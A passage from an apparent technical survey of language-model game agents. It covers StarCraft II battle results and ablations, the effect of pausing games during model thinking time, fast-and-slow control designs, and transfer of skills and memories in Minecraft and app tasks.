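| 8 Marines, 1 Medivac | 2 Siege Tanks | 0 | 5 |
| 8 Marines | 2 Photon Cannons, 1 Warp Prism | 0 | 5 |
| 2 Stalkers | 1 Spine Crawler | 0 | 0 |
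| 6 Reapers | 8 Zealots | 0 | 0 |
| 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 20.4 | 18.3 |

Ma and colleagues report a higher average for Qwen3-VL-30B, 23.8 percent, because their list has a thirteenth entry. The list gives 60 percent for the battle with mixed Protoss and Terran units ("mixed_units") and 90 percent for "vlm_attention_1". In the March 2025 version, "vlm_attention_1" was a battle with the same two armies. If the two entries are the same battle, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 15 comparisons, given 20 games per entry.

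AVA does best in battles where its units can stand still and shoot, provided they shoot the right enemy, and does badly where they have to keep moving. Reapers shoot from a distance and Zealots fight hand to hand, so Reapers facing Zealots need to retreat while their weapons reload, turn to fire, and retreat again, which players call kiting. When two Stalkers fight a Spine Crawler, a defensive building that rarely moves, one can back away while the other fights, because a Stalker's shields recharge when nothing is hitting it.

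AVA often failed to win battles even when its tactics seemed sensible. Ma and colleagues show AVA splitting eight Marines into groups of three, three and two, so that one tank shell could not hit them all. They present this as a skill that emerged without training, but Qwen-VL-Plus won none of its games in that battle. The paper's example of careful target selection comes from another battle that AVA never won. In it, AVA picks a wounded Zergling whose neighbours the Colossi's beam would also hit.

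### What target ranking, facts and roles contribute

The AVA ablation tests every combination of three components, which rank targets, look up facts and assign roles. The win rates are the same as in the March 2025 version, where GPT-4-Turbo played the battle with mixed Protoss and Terran units.

| Components | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Roles | 24% |
| Facts | 26% |
| Targets | 50% |
| Roles and facts | 65% |
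| Targets and facts | 70% |
| Roles and targets | 71% |
| All three | 87% |

How much a component seems to add depends on which others the agent already has. Target ranking adds 30 points to an agent with no other components, 47 to one with roles, and 22 to one with roles and facts. A fair way to divide the total gain of 67 points is to add the components in every possible order and average each one's gain, which is called its Shapley value in cooperative game theory.

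| Order of adding | Gain from targets | Gain from facts | Gain from roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets, facts, roles | 30 | 20 | 17 |
| Targets, roles, facts | 30 | 16 | 21 |
| Facts, targets, roles | 44 | 6 | 17 |
| Facts, roles, targets | 22 | 6 | 39 |
| Roles, targets, facts | 47 | 16 | 4 |
| Roles, facts, targets | 22 | 41 | 4 |
| Average | 32.5 | 17.5 | 17 |

Target ranking therefore accounts for nearly half of the gain, and facts and roles for about a quarter each. The reliability of this split depends on the number of games. With 100 games per version, each average would have a standard error of about 3 points, and the 15-point lead of targets over facts would be about three standard errors. With 20 games, the standard error would be about 7 points, and chance could easily explain the lead. A win rate of 87 percent is impossible in 20 games, so 100 is more likely.

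The strangest result is that roles and facts together add 45 points. Roles alone add only 4 and facts alone add 6, and chance could produce gains that small even with 100 games. Perhaps a unit with a role makes better use of facts about its enemies. But it is hard to tell what these versions of the agent did. AVA normally looks up facts about its priority targets, so a version that doesn't rank targets must choose what to look up in some other way, and the published pseudocode has no step for assigning roles.

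The ablation also covers only one battle, which suits AVA's components unusually well. It has eight kinds of enemy, so which one AVA kills first matters a great deal, and facts about each kind can help it choose. In 3m, all the enemies are Marines, so facts about Marines can't help AVA choose between them. The ablation did not test the screenshot or the tactical plan from the first step, so their contributions are unknown.

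### The comparison with reinforcement learning

According to the current version of the paper, AVA clearly outperforms agents trained by reinforcement learning. These agents learned to play from images over 5 million game steps. Training on 3m took 65 to 80 hours on two A100 graphics processors. The abstract lists their peak win rate as 19.3 percent, but a table in the same paper lists 27.1 percent for QMIX, one of the algorithms. Both are far below GPT-4o's 81 percent on 3m.

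But the same algorithms almost never lose the original version of 3m. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) reports median win rates of 100 percent for MAPPO and IPPO and 96.9 percent for QMIX. AVACraft adapts six of its single-player battles from SMAC. On the originals of all six, including two Colossi against 64 Zerglings, MAPPO reached 100 percent and QMIX at least 92.2 percent. *MALib* (2021) reports that a standard version of QMIX took 5,625 seconds, or about an hour and a half, to reach 80 percent on 3m.

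Several differences in the set-up probably explain why the algorithms did so much worse in AVACraft:

- In SMAC, each unit's network receives exact numbers for the distance, health and type of the units near it. In AVACraft, the networks had to learn to read images of 160 × 120 pixels. The VLMs received images with up to about 100 times as many pixels, along with exact health figures as text.
- In one setting, the trained agents also received the text, but only after a general-purpose language encoder had compressed it into 768 numbers. Such encoders capture the topic of a text well and are probably much worse at preserving a particular unit's health.
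- SMAC by default rewards damage and kills as well as victories. AVACraft rewards only the final result, so an agent that never wins gets no sign that it is improving.
- Yu and colleagues trained for up to 10 million steps, twice as long.

The comparison shows that 5 million steps is not enough to learn these battles from small images and a sparse reward, but not that a VLM chooses better targets than a trained agent with the same information. Ma and colleagues could test this by giving the trained agents the unit list as numbers, or by taking the exact figures away from the VLM.

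The near-perfect results on SMAC also have weaknesses. *SMACv2* (2022) points out that the original battles lack randomness, so an agent can do well by learning a fixed sequence of moves that ignores what the enemy does. Ma and colleagues add that the built-in opponent heads for the place where its enemies started and stops when they move out of range, a flaw that an agent can learn to exploit through training. AVA can play a new battle without training on it first, which is an advantage even if a trained agent would eventually play it better.

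To compare how the two kinds of agent play, Ma and colleagues also had people rate replays. Each rater watched ten, five of each kind, without knowing which agent was playing. They scored each replay from 1 to 5 for how far the agent avoided exploiting bugs, how coherent its decisions were and how human it seemed. Ma and colleagues report seven raters in the text, but their table lists groups of three, three and two, which makes eight.

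The scores are only weak evidence because there were so few raters. The statistical test also wrongly treats five scores from the same person as independent. Raters may see better reasoning in whichever side wins, so a fair comparison would need equal numbers of wins from both kinds of agent.

### Other language models in similar battles

Li and colleagues tested language models on six SMAC battles in the LLM-PySC2 environment, with at least 20 games per model and battle. Their harness doesn't rank targets or assign roles the way AVA does, but it supplies facts about nearby units. In the battle with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, GPT-4o won 20 percent of its games and the best model, GLM-4-Plus, won 25 percent. AVA scored 20 to 25 percent in its version of that battle, so its extra components gave no visible advantage there. The comparison is rough because the models differ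 and LLM-PySC2 gives orders to groups of units.

None of the models in LLM-PySC2 won with three Stalkers against three Zealots. They left the Stalkers standing still under attack instead of having them back away and keep shooting. In the mixed battle, the Stalkers sometimes fled, so their own Zealots died sooner. Some models mistook their own units for enemies.

Results also varied widely between tasks with the same kind of unit. GPT-4o won every game in which its Stalkers had to intercept enemy transports, but none in which they had to beat a group of Roaches by using Blink, a short-range teleport. Intercepting a transport requires little more than choosing the target, whereas Blink has to be used at the right moment.

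Li and colleagues' whole matches give the clearest evidence that fine control is the difficulty. GPT-4o-mini played 12 games per setting. At Lv3, it won 92 percent when one model gave the whole army simple orders, such as attack or retreat, and none when separate models controlled groups of units in detail. The part of the agent that ran the economy was the same in both settings, so detailed control by language models lost an advantage that had been enough to win with simple orders.

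Li and colleagues advise against comparing their results with those of reinforcement-learning agents, which give orders at a different rate. The same caution applies to AVA's results.

### Whether 0 percent marks a ceiling

Ma and colleagues conclude that the battles AVA never wins show "genuine capability ceilings of current VLMs". They argue that the software must work because Qwen3-VL-30B won 90 percent of its games on "vlm_attention_1", so the model must be causing the failures elsewhere.

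This argument is incomplete, because a harness that works with 13 units may not work with 66. Many units overlap in a screenshot of 64 Zerglings, and a 10 × 10 grid allows only rough positioning. The 90 percent result shows that orders reach the game, but not that the available observations and orders are good enough for every battle. Twenty defeats in 20 games are also compatible with a true win rate of up to 17 percent, according to the exact method also used for VARP's fights.

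Other language models have won the Colossus battle. GLM-4-Plus won one of its 20 games there in LLM-PySC2. JEV-Star, the later agent from Ma and colleagues, won one of its three games on that map using unit data without screenshots. These agents used different harnesses and faced a different version of the opponent. Two wins are too few to show that any model plays the battle well, but they disprove the claim that language models cannot win it. Neither study included the battle between Reapers and Zealots, so that claim remains untested there.

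A direct test would be to connect a simple hand-written program to AVA's interface, with the same grid and two orders per second. If the program won with the Reapers, AVA's losses would be due to the VLM's decisions. If the program also lost, the interface would be at least partly responsible. Reapers have to switch between shooting and retreating every time their weapons reload, so an agent that picks the right target can still lose if its next order comes too late.

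## Thinking time: paused games and fast and slow control

While a model is thinking, the game can change enough to make its order wrong. Three Marines shooting together kill an enemy Marine in under two seconds, but GPT-4o takes an average of 2.3 seconds per decision in AVA. In a live battle, many of its orders would target units that were already dead. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) calls the time from an observation to the resulting action the "action age".

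Most agents avoid this problem because their harness pauses the game engine while the model thinks. VARP could hardly play without pausing, because each decision takes 90 seconds, during which an enemy such as Bullguard could attack a motionless character. Zhang and colleagues, who built StarWM, call pausing the common protocol for language-model agents in StarCraft II.

Ma and colleagues don't mention pausing in the AVA paper, but their pseudocode advances the game only after the model has answered. The timing also strongly suggests that the game pauses, because AVA makes two decisions per second of game time and even the fastest model they timed, GPT-4o-mini, needs 1.2 seconds for one. The battle with three Marines on each side takes an average of 150 decisions, which is 75 seconds of game time and, with GPT-4o, almost six minutes of thinking.

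| Agent | Model | Time per decision | Does the game wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARP | Several calls to a VLM | 90 s | Yes |
| StarWM agent with summaries | Qwen3-8B | 14.9 s | Yes |
| StarWM agent | Qwen3-8B | 11.6 s | Yes |
| The same playing model alone | Qwen3-8B | 2.0 s | Yes |
| AVA | Qwen3-VL-30B | 4.5 s | Apparently |
| AVA | GPT-4o | 2.3 s | Apparently |
| JEV-Star, plans | GPT-6 Astra | 27.6 s (median) | No |
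| JEV-Star, actions | Jev | 0.42 s (median) | No |

The JEV-Star figures are for whole matches. The times come from different hardware and prompts, so only the large differences mean much.

### What a paused result shows

*From Watching to Playing* (2026), a paper on agents that write their own game simulators, also pauses the game for its baseline models and says its scores therefore "reflect decision quality rather than reaction speed". Pausing is a reasonable way to test which of two models chooses better from the same observation. Whether the choice would still be useful in a live game depends on how fast the situation changes. Iron ore stays where it is while a Minecraft agent thinks about its next tool, but an agent has little time to dodge an axe that is already falling.

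Pausing also favours agents that think for longer, because the score reflects the benefit of the extra thinking but not the time it takes. Zhang and colleagues timed four Qwen3-8B versions at Lv7, and the one that won most often, with StarWM and summaries, was also the slowest. Without summaries, the StarWM agent takes 11.6 seconds to reach a decision based on a forecast of the next five seconds, so in a live match those five seconds would be over before it gave the order. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and suggest predicting only what changes, or using a smaller simulator.

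*Orak* (2025), a benchmark of 12 games, tested the same StarCraft II agents with the game paused while they thought and in real time. At the hard level, every model scored zero in real time. At the easy level, all of them had perfect scores with pauses, but only GPT-4o kept its perfect score in real time. GPT-4o took 27.2 seconds per step, so it could act only about twice a minute, and Gemini 2.5 Pro took 99.2 seconds. Speed alone doesn't explain the result, because GPT-4o-mini was faster than GPT-4o, at 19.6 seconds, and did worse.

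In a live test, a slow network connection can make a model look slow. *OmniGameArena* (2026) therefore stops the game during the model call, measures how long the model itself took, and runs the game for that long before carrying out the action. It uses this method only for models whose own thinking time it could separate from network delays and retries. In one competitive game, each player completed only about 18 actions, compared with the roughly 42 allowed when thinking used no game time, and many matches ended in low-scoring draws.

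### JEV-Star: a fast model with a lasting plan

JEV-Star, which Ma and colleagues introduced in September 2026, plays whole StarCraft II matches without pausing. It uses two models. Jev, a commercial model made to select from a list of options, chooses the next action. GPT-6 Astra writes a plan that stays in force until it replaces it:

$$\text{plan}_{\text{new}} = \text{GPT-6}(\text{plan}_{\text{old}},\, o_s), \qquad a_t = \text{Jev}(\text{options}_t,\, \text{plan},\, o_t)$$

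Here $o_s$ is the observation from which GPT-6 starts planning. At each decision, Jev receives the latest observation $o_t$, the current plan and a list of the actions that the game and the plan allow. It picks one as its action $a_t$.

The harness calls Jev at most once per second. It considers a new plan about once a minute of game time, or earlier if something important happens. In the four matches that JEV-Star won at Lv5 to Lv7, GPT-6 wrote 62 plans in 53 minutes. Jev makes about 25 decisions in the time that GPT-6 needs for one plan. If a plan is late or invalid, the old one stays in use.

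A plan is therefore about half a minute out of date when it takes effect. That delay would be too long for aiming, but it matters little for a plan that covers targets for workers and bases, production priorities, resources to save, and whether the army should attack or defend.

### Saving for a second base

A Protoss player needs a Nexus to start a new base, and it costs 400 minerals. Ma and colleagues first let Jev play without a planner against Lv2, the second-weakest opponent. Jev's list contained only actions it could afford at that moment. It never held more than 335 minerals, so the Nexus never appeared on the list.

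At 335 minerals, the agent is 65 short of a second base, and its workers can gather the rest in a few seconds. But the list also includes a Zealot, a basic soldier, for 100. If Jev buys it, the agent has 235 minerals and is 165 short. Each such purchase is reasonable on its own, but together they keep the agent from saving enough for the base. When the match reached its 20-minute time limit without a win, the agent had 68 workers at a single base, about three times as many as one base can use efficiently.

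With the planner, the harness enforces the saving. In the first match at Lv7, 1 minute 34 seconds into the game, GPT-6 wrote a plan for Jev to build up to two bases, starting the second at around 19 workers. The harness then removed lower-priority purchases from the list, though it can still allow emergency spending on defence or supply. At 2:56 the agent had 400 minerals, the Nexus appeared on the list, and Jev chose it in 0.39 seconds. The agent had 22 workers by then, so it started the second base slightly later than planned.

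Without a planner, Jev never had the option of a second base, so its failure doesn't show that it cannot understand the value of one. This decision also didn't require a large model, since a single hand-written rule that reserves 400 minerals at 19 workers would have had the same effect. But GPT-6 can set such targets for many situations, including ones for which nobody has written a rule.

The plan commits the army in a similar way. If a single army size separates attacking from retreating, losing one soldier can turn an attack into a retreat, so JEV-Star uses two thresholds. Later in the same match, the plan allowed an attack with at least 44 supply (a measure of army size), ordered a retreat only below 26, and required the agent to keep to either choice for at least 30 seconds. In its match, Jev alone had ordered six attacks and seven retreats, and five of the attacks turned into retreats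 within two seconds. No attack was reversed that quickly in the four matches that JEV-Star won.

### Four wins and a loss

| Version | Opponent | Result | Game time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | Lv2 | No win by the time limit | 20:00 |
| Jev and GPT-6 | Lv5 | Win | 13:28 |
| Jev and GPT-6 | Lv6 | Win | 10:49 |
| Jev and GPT-6 | Lv7 | Win | 12:48 |
| Jev and GPT-6 | Lv7 | Win | 15:55 |
| Jev and GPT-6 | Lv8 | Loss | 10:14 |

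These wins show that an agent built from general-purpose models can, without pausing the game, beat the strongest opponent that does not cheat. They are too few to show reliably how often it would do so. By the exact method used for VARP's fights, four wins in four are compatible with a true win rate as low as 40 percent, and two in two with one as low as 16 percent. All the matches were Protoss against Zerg on one map, with eight starting workers instead of the usual twelve.

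At Lv8, where the opponent can see through the fog of war, the agent's army was worth 900 in resources after five minutes, while the opponent's was worth 1,525. The agent lost without ordering an attack.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated the effect of planning. They added GPT-6 at the same time as they improved the action descriptions and the code that executes the actions, and Jev alone never played at Lv5 to Lv7. A proper test would compare runs with and without the planner, using the same code and opponents, and then remove the saving rule and the attack thresholds one at a time.

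Game code also handles much of the fast control. It places buildings, distributes workers, turns "attack" into orders for individual units, and keeps carrying out the army's last instruction between decisions. In the four wins, Jev chose to wait in 68 percent of its decisions. Jev could run the economy and direct the army by choosing among about 70 commands in less than a second, without having to control each shot.

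The four wins cost an average of $3.71 each in model fees. Jev made nearly all the calls but accounted for only $0.15 of that, and GPT-6 accounted for the other $3.56. Planning less often would therefore save far more money than making Jev cheaper.

### Battles in which the game does wait

Jev does have to control every unit in Ma and colleagues' second set of tests, on 35 small battle maps. The game pauses until every unit has an order, then advances eight engine steps, or about 0.36 seconds. Collecting the orders takes a median of 0.47 seconds and sometimes about two, so even this fast model would fall behind in a live battle. The planner, GPT-6, is too slow to help during a battle, since it takes a median of 37 seconds to write a plan and the battles last 14 seconds on average. It therefore writes one plan per map in advance, and the agent uses that plan for all three battles on the map.

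With these plans and the improved code, the agent killed an average of 37.69 percent of enemy units, up from 16.50 percent. The share rose on 25 maps and fell on only three, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Wins rose only from 3 to 7 in 105 battles, a difference that chance could easily produce ($p \approx 0.33$). In the battle with three Marines on each side, the share of enemies killed rose from zero to two thirds, but the agent won none of its three attempts.

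The game waited for each of Jev's decisions, so slow responses can't explain the remaining defeats. Jev chose to attack in 2,629 of the 2,662 cases where a unit had a loaded weapon and a target in range. It was much worse at using the time between shots. In 930 decisions, a unit was reloading within an enemy's melee range and could have moved further away. Jev moved it away 63 times and ordered another attack 794 times. Backing away is not right in every such case, but AVA showed the same weakness with its Reapers.

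Jev also chooses each unit's action separately, so two healers can pick the same wounded soldier. The game rejected 500 healing orders because another unit was already treating the target. A shared plan doesn't prevent this unless something also tracks which unit has taken which job.

### Planning and acting at once in Minecraft

Voyager pauses the Minecraft server while it waits for GPT-4 to respond. This can't be done on a server with other players, because the pause would stop them too. *Parallelized Planning-Acting for Multi-Agent LLM Systems in Minecraft* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent two program threads that run at the same time, one for planning and one for acting.

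The planning thread repeatedly sends the language model the agent's latest observation $O_i$, the team's chat $C$, the action in progress $A_i$ and fixed instructions $S$. The model returns a new action and a yes-or-no answer on whether to interrupt the current one:

$$A_i^{\text{new}}, \text{flag} = \text{LLM}(S, O_i, C, A_i)$$

Each action the model proposes goes into a buffer that holds only one entry, so it overwrites the previous proposal. If the model makes three non-urgent proposals while the agent is carrying out an action, the agent finishes that action and then takes up only the last one. It skips the first two, which the model made with older information. If a proposal is urgent, the acting thread stops its current action immediately. In one example, an agent fighting the Ender Dragon had 1.2 of its 20 health points left. A human teammate told it to stop attacking, and the model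 interrupted the fight so the agent could eat a golden apple.

Running the threads together also saves time. For $n$ actions without interruptions, the two designs take

$$T_{\text{serial}} = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(T_{\text{plan}}^{(k)} + T_{\text{act}}^{(k)}\right), \qquad T_{\text{parallel}} = T_{\text{plan}}^{(1)} + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\max\left(T_{\text{plan}}^{(k)}, T_{\text{act}}^{(k-1)}\right) + T_{\text{act}}^{(n)}$$

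With ten actions that each take 5 seconds to plan and 30 to carry out, the total falls from 350 seconds to 305, because the agent waits only for the first plan. If each action takes 1 second to carry out, the total falls only from 60 seconds to 51, because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. The design therefore suits long actions. Li and colleagues use a hand-written library of long skills that can obtain more than 790 kinds of item and, like Odyssey's, handles the prerequisites. A single agent obtained a diamond in all of its runs, in 6.2 minutes on average. When the library no longer handled prerequisites, the agent never obtained a stone tool.

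The clearest test of the two threads is a fight between a team of agents that plan while they act and a team that stop to think before each action. Both teams start with identical supplies, and the server never pauses. In ten matches with two players a side and ten with three, the parallel teams had a clear advantage. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to interruptions, which let an agent change targets or heal in time. But the other team had neither interruptions nor overlapping threads, so the matches don't show how much each contributed.

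The boss fights mostly measure the effect of team size. Each agent started beside the boss with diamond armour, a bow and arrows. The table shows success rates over 12 attempts.

| Boss | 3 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elder Guardian | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wither | 42% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Ender Dragon | 0% | 42% | 92% | 100% |

These agents received text observations. When teams of ten used screenshots instead, their success rate against the dragon fell from 92 to 50 percent. The vision model was slower and described the scene less accurately. Repeating the fights with pauses would show how much of the drop came from the delay.

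### Covering the wait

An agent that cannot interrupt itself can still queue enough actions to last until the next answer. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) does this with actions of 0.2 seconds each. The model sees the current screen and the actions still in the queue, and plans what should follow them. Let $L$ be the time a model call takes, $P$ the length of the queue when the call starts and $C$ the length of the new actions. When the answer arrives, $P - L$ seconds of the old queue remain, and together with the new actions they must last through the next call:

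$$(P - L) + C \geq L \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P + C \geq 2L$$

A model that answers in 2 seconds must therefore plan at least 4 seconds ahead. With the StarWM agent's delay of 11.6 seconds, it would have to plan more than 23 seconds ahead. A longer queue of actions keeps the character moving but delays its first possible response to anything new.

A model can replace fixed actions with instructions that respond to the game. The agent in *RTSGameBench* (2026) still pauses a strategy game for each model call, but the model gives every group of units several movement orders and conditions for switching between them. The units then follow these without further calls. *AutoPILOT* (2026) goes further by having a general model write small control programs during play, which keep reacting to the screen while the model thinks. Other systems get their speed from training. CombatVLA, for example, takes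 1.85 seconds per decision.

*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) gets both fast and slow control from an existing model without extra training. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, a background process plans a course of action, such as turning right until the gun points at the rightmost enemy. A faster routine turns the plan into an action for each frame and stops computing as soon as the choice is clear. The agent reacted much faster than a version that reasoned before each action, while keeping the benefit of the reasoning.

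## What carries over to new tasks, worlds and models

An agent needs less thinking time when it can reuse what it has already learned. Transfer is improvement in a new setting that comes from something the agent acquired elsewhere. The new setting may have a different task, world, map, opponent or model. The agent may carry over facts, records of past episodes, skills or trained weights.

Whether an agent's knowledge carries over depends on what it describes and how it is stored. A Minecraft agent can reuse a recipe in any world, but a note about where the diamonds are is useless in a world with a different seed. A different model can use a text note, whereas trained weights normally work only in the model they belong to.

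Good performance in a new setting isn't enough to show transfer. A language model may craft a wooden pickaxe in a new world simply because it read the recipe in its training text. The necessary control is the same agent in the same new setting without the carried item:

$$\text{transfer} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{with the item}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{without the item})$$

If an agent performs worse with a carried item than without it, researchers call the effect negative transfer. Voyager's test in a new world made this comparison by running the agent with and without its skill library. Comparing an agent that has a memory with a different agent that has none doesn't isolate transfer, because the two also differ in other ways.

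### Echo and reasoning by analogy

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Transfer for Multimodal LLM Agents in Minecraft Game*, present Echo, an agent designed to apply past successes to tasks it has not tried. (This is a different group from the one behind Optimus-1.) Echo describes each task along five dimensions:

- Structure is how things are arranged, such as the shape of a recipe on the crafting grid.
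- Attributes are physical properties, such as material and hardness.
- Process is the order of steps and what each one changes.
- Function is what an object is for.
- Interaction is how the agent operates something and what feedback it gets.

To find a new task, Echo picks one from its memory of successful tasks, such as the most recently learned, and retrieves the stored tasks whose descriptions are most similar across the five dimensions. It then prompts the model to look for patterns these tasks share, such as the same recipe shape or material family (the prompt is printed in the supplement to *Experience Transfer for Multimodal LLM Agents in Minecraft Game*). The model proposes one new task that is feasible now, with a list of steps and checks. Echo tries the task in the game and stores it only if it succeeds. JARVIS-1 searches its memory for help with a goal it already has, while Echo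 also uses its memory to choose the goal.

In one example, Echo has crafted a wooden pickaxe from planks and sticks. Planks and stone have similar functions as materials for tools and buildings, so the model proposes a stone pickaxe. It keeps the sticks and the crafting table, replaces the planks with stone, and adds a step for mining the stone with the wooden pickaxe.

An agent that has smelted iron ore into an ingot can infer that gold ore can be smelted too. Only part of the plan carries over, though. A stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, but gold ore requires an iron pickaxe, so an agent that copied the whole plan for iron would fail to mine the gold.

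Li and colleagues report that Echo unlocked new items 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast as four other agents. It started slowly and then unlocked several similar items in quick succession. They also measured how often agents that began without task knowledge succeeded at twelve tasks, such as crafting a bed, a furnace or a set of swords. These agents included MP5, which looks around for missing information, and MrSteve, which remembers what happened, where and when. The table averages the twelve success rates.

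| Agent | First 10 episodes | First 30 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| MrSteve | 24% | 45% |
| Voyager | 26% | 51% |
| MP5 | 37% | 65% |
| JARVIS-1 | 45% | 76% |
| Echo, 1 example in the prompt | 40% | 70% |
| Echo, 2 examples | 44% | 75% |
| Echo, 4 examples | 44% | 77% |
| Echo, 8 examples | 48% | 82% |

With eight examples, Echo scored about 5 points higher than JARVIS-1. Every rate in the original table is a multiple of 2.5 percent, which suggests 40 runs per task. If so, the lead is about two standard errors and is probably real.

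The table has no row for Echo without examples, the control that would measure transfer. The best available substitute is the rise from 70 to 82 percent between one example and eight, which suggests that past tasks help. The speed-up of 1.3 to 1.7 times is relative to other agents, so it reflects every difference between them and Echo. Echo's model also had extra training on task instructions and records of past attempts, so only its memory started from scratch.

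Echo's lead also depends on the test. In a separate run of 30 episodes, Echo ended at 45 percent and MP5 at 43. JARVIS-1 reached only 35, although it had been well ahead of MP5 on the twelve tasks.

Li and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time. Success on tasks with several crafting steps fell by 12 percent without process and by 9 percent without structure, and success on single recipes fell by 11 percent without attributes. But they also report that keeping only one dimension hurt performance much less than removing one. Keeping one means removing the other four, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each dimension contributes separately.

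### How much Minecraft's recipes help

Minecraft is unusually well suited to analogy. Its five basic tools (sword, pickaxe, axe, shovel and hoe) each come in wood, stone, iron, gold and diamond, and only the material in a tool's recipe changes. An agent that knows the five wooden tools can therefore work out 20 more recipes by substitution, and will unlock several at once whenever it obtains a new material. Li and colleagues observed this burst of similar items.

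A much simpler form of analogy can use the same regularity. XENON, the agent in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, receives feedback only on whether each attempt succeeded. If every available action for obtaining an item keeps failing, XENON replaces its stored recipe with the ingredients of the most similarly named items it has already made. If that keeps failing too, it treats the item as possibly nonexistent and stops relying on it in other recipes. With a 7-billion-parameter model, XENON outperformed earlier agents that used much larger ones. If item names alone are such a good guide, Echo may not need five dimensions to find most of the useful analogies.

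It is also unclear whether Echo infers recipes from experience or recalls them from training. Its language model was probably trained on text saying that gold ore smelts into gold ingots, so an example about iron may only prompt it to recall this. Testing Echo in a version of Minecraft with altered recipes would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the new recipes still followed a pattern, an agent that reasons from experience should find it, while one that relies on training text should fail. If similar items no longer had similar recipes, Echo's analogies should stop helping or even do harm. XENON's developers changed the game's rules and report that their agent coped. Li and colleagues tested Echo only with the normal rules, which they call simple and consistent, and they expect transfer to be harder in the real world.

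### Whole tasks or parts of tasks

What an agent learns about iron carries over to smelting gold but not to mining it, which suggests storing the parts of a task separately. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 11 language models on computer tasks. It compared an agent that worked through each task in a single run and wrote one skill at the end with an agent that split the task into subtasks and wrote a skill after each. Both agents wrote their skills either as text notes or as Python functions. Before each new task or subtask, the harness retrieved up to five skills with similar descriptions.

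Each agent also played without skills, a control that the Echo experiments lack. The table shows average success over all models and tasks.

| Agent | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill per whole task | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| One skill per subtask | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

Skills from whole tasks lowered average success, while skills from subtasks raised it. The effects are small, but they recurred when Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with four of the models and a different task order. In the repeat, whole-task skills lowered success by 1.6 points as text and 6.9 as code, while subtask skills raised it by 3.6 points as text and 2.5 as code.

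Skills written from a whole task can be hard to reuse. For example, one agent had to order all the weightlifting benches in an online cart. The function it wrote from the whole task kept the product's name as its default setting. The subtask functions logged in, filtered a cart and placed an order, so they are useful for other purchases.

Feng and colleagues gave the whole-task agent the other agent's library to check that the skills themselves made the difference. With two of the models, its success averaged 9.9 points higher with the borrowed skills than with its own. On one of the three sets of tasks, it also did 12.4 points better than with no skills. On the other two, the borrowed skills only brought it back to about the level it had reached without any.

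Part of the subtask skills' advantage may come from their correctness rather than their size. Neither agent checked whether a task had succeeded before storing a skill, and 75 to 83 percent of the skills, depending on the version, came from failed tasks. Feng and colleagues argue that failure can't explain the gap because both agents learned from failed tasks at similar rates. But a failed task can contain several successful subtasks, so the subtask skills were probably correct more often. Testing both kinds of skill after removing the ones that don't work would show whether correctness explains part of the advantage.

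One of the eleven models, GPT-OSS-120B, accounts for nearly half of the average loss from whole-task code. For the other ten, the average loss was about 2.5 points. GPT-OSS-120B's score on one set of tasks fell from 27.3 to 1.0 percent when it had whole-task functions. In 69 percent of those tasks it stopped within two steps, because it called the retrieved function once and treated the task as finished. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better with subtask skills as code than as text on two of the three sets of tasks, so text isn't the better format for every model.

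### Predicting which skills will transfer

Feng and colleagues also propose a score that estimates how useful a skill will be before an agent tries it. Let $c_j$ be the similarity between the skill's description and task $j$, for $N$ tasks in total. The score multiplies two quantities:

$$\text{specificity} = \Pr\left[\max_j c_j \geq \cos(t_i, t_k)\right], \qquad \text{abstractness} = \frac{\exp H(\text{softmax}(c/\tau))}{N}$$

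Specificity is the probability that the skill is at least as close to its nearest task as two randomly chosen tasks, $t_i$ and $t_k$, are to each other. It is low for a skill that resembles no real task. Abstractness measures how evenly the skill's relevance is spread across tasks, using the entropy $H$ with $\tau$ set to 0.1. It is 1 if the skill is equally relevant to every task, and $1/N$ if it is relevant to only one. For example, "order weightlifting benches" is specific but not abstract, "be careful" is the reverse, and "filter a cart" is a reasonable compromise.

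When Feng and colleagues split each library in half by this score, the agent did better with the higher-scoring half in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 5.2 points. The score is therefore useful for pruning a library but doesn't replace testing the skills. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) also finds that more abstract memories transfer better between different kinds of programming task.

### How far this applies to games

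The three test environments were AppWorld (simulated phone and shopping apps), OfficeBench (documents, email and spreadsheets) and KramaBench (data analysis). Like Minecraft crafting, they have long tasks in which steps depend on earlier ones. Different tasks also share parts, such as the crafting table that many Minecraft tasks need or the login that many app tasks need.

But nothing in these environments attacks the agent or moves while it thinks, and a correct command normally works. The agents also worked only with text. The results are therefore more relevant to crafting and to the economy in StarCraft II than to VARP's fights, where a move can fail if it comes a fraction of a second late.

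Feng and colleagues classify Voyager's programs as whole-task code, the combination that performed worst in their experiment. Yet Voyager's library helped it in a new world. The two results are compatible because Voyager's tasks are short. Mining eight cobblestones is a whole task for Voyager but would be one subtask of making a furnace. Voyager also checks that a program has succeeded before storing it. For games, this suggests saving skills about the size of one subtask, and only after they have worked.

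### Giving one model another's memory

Optimus-1 stores its recipes and experiences outside its language model, so a different model can use them. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4V with two open models, Deepseek-VL and InternLM-XComposer2-VL, and ran each with and without the memory. The memory raised success rates by a factor of 2 to 6, depending on the group of tasks. With it, both models outperformed GPT-4V without memory on many of the tasks.

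These factors make the gains sound larger than they are, because the open models rarely succeeded without help. Going from 2 to 12 percent is a sixfold improvement, but the agent still fails most of the time. GPT-4V without memory never succeeded on iron tasks or anything harder, so any success on those tasks beats it.

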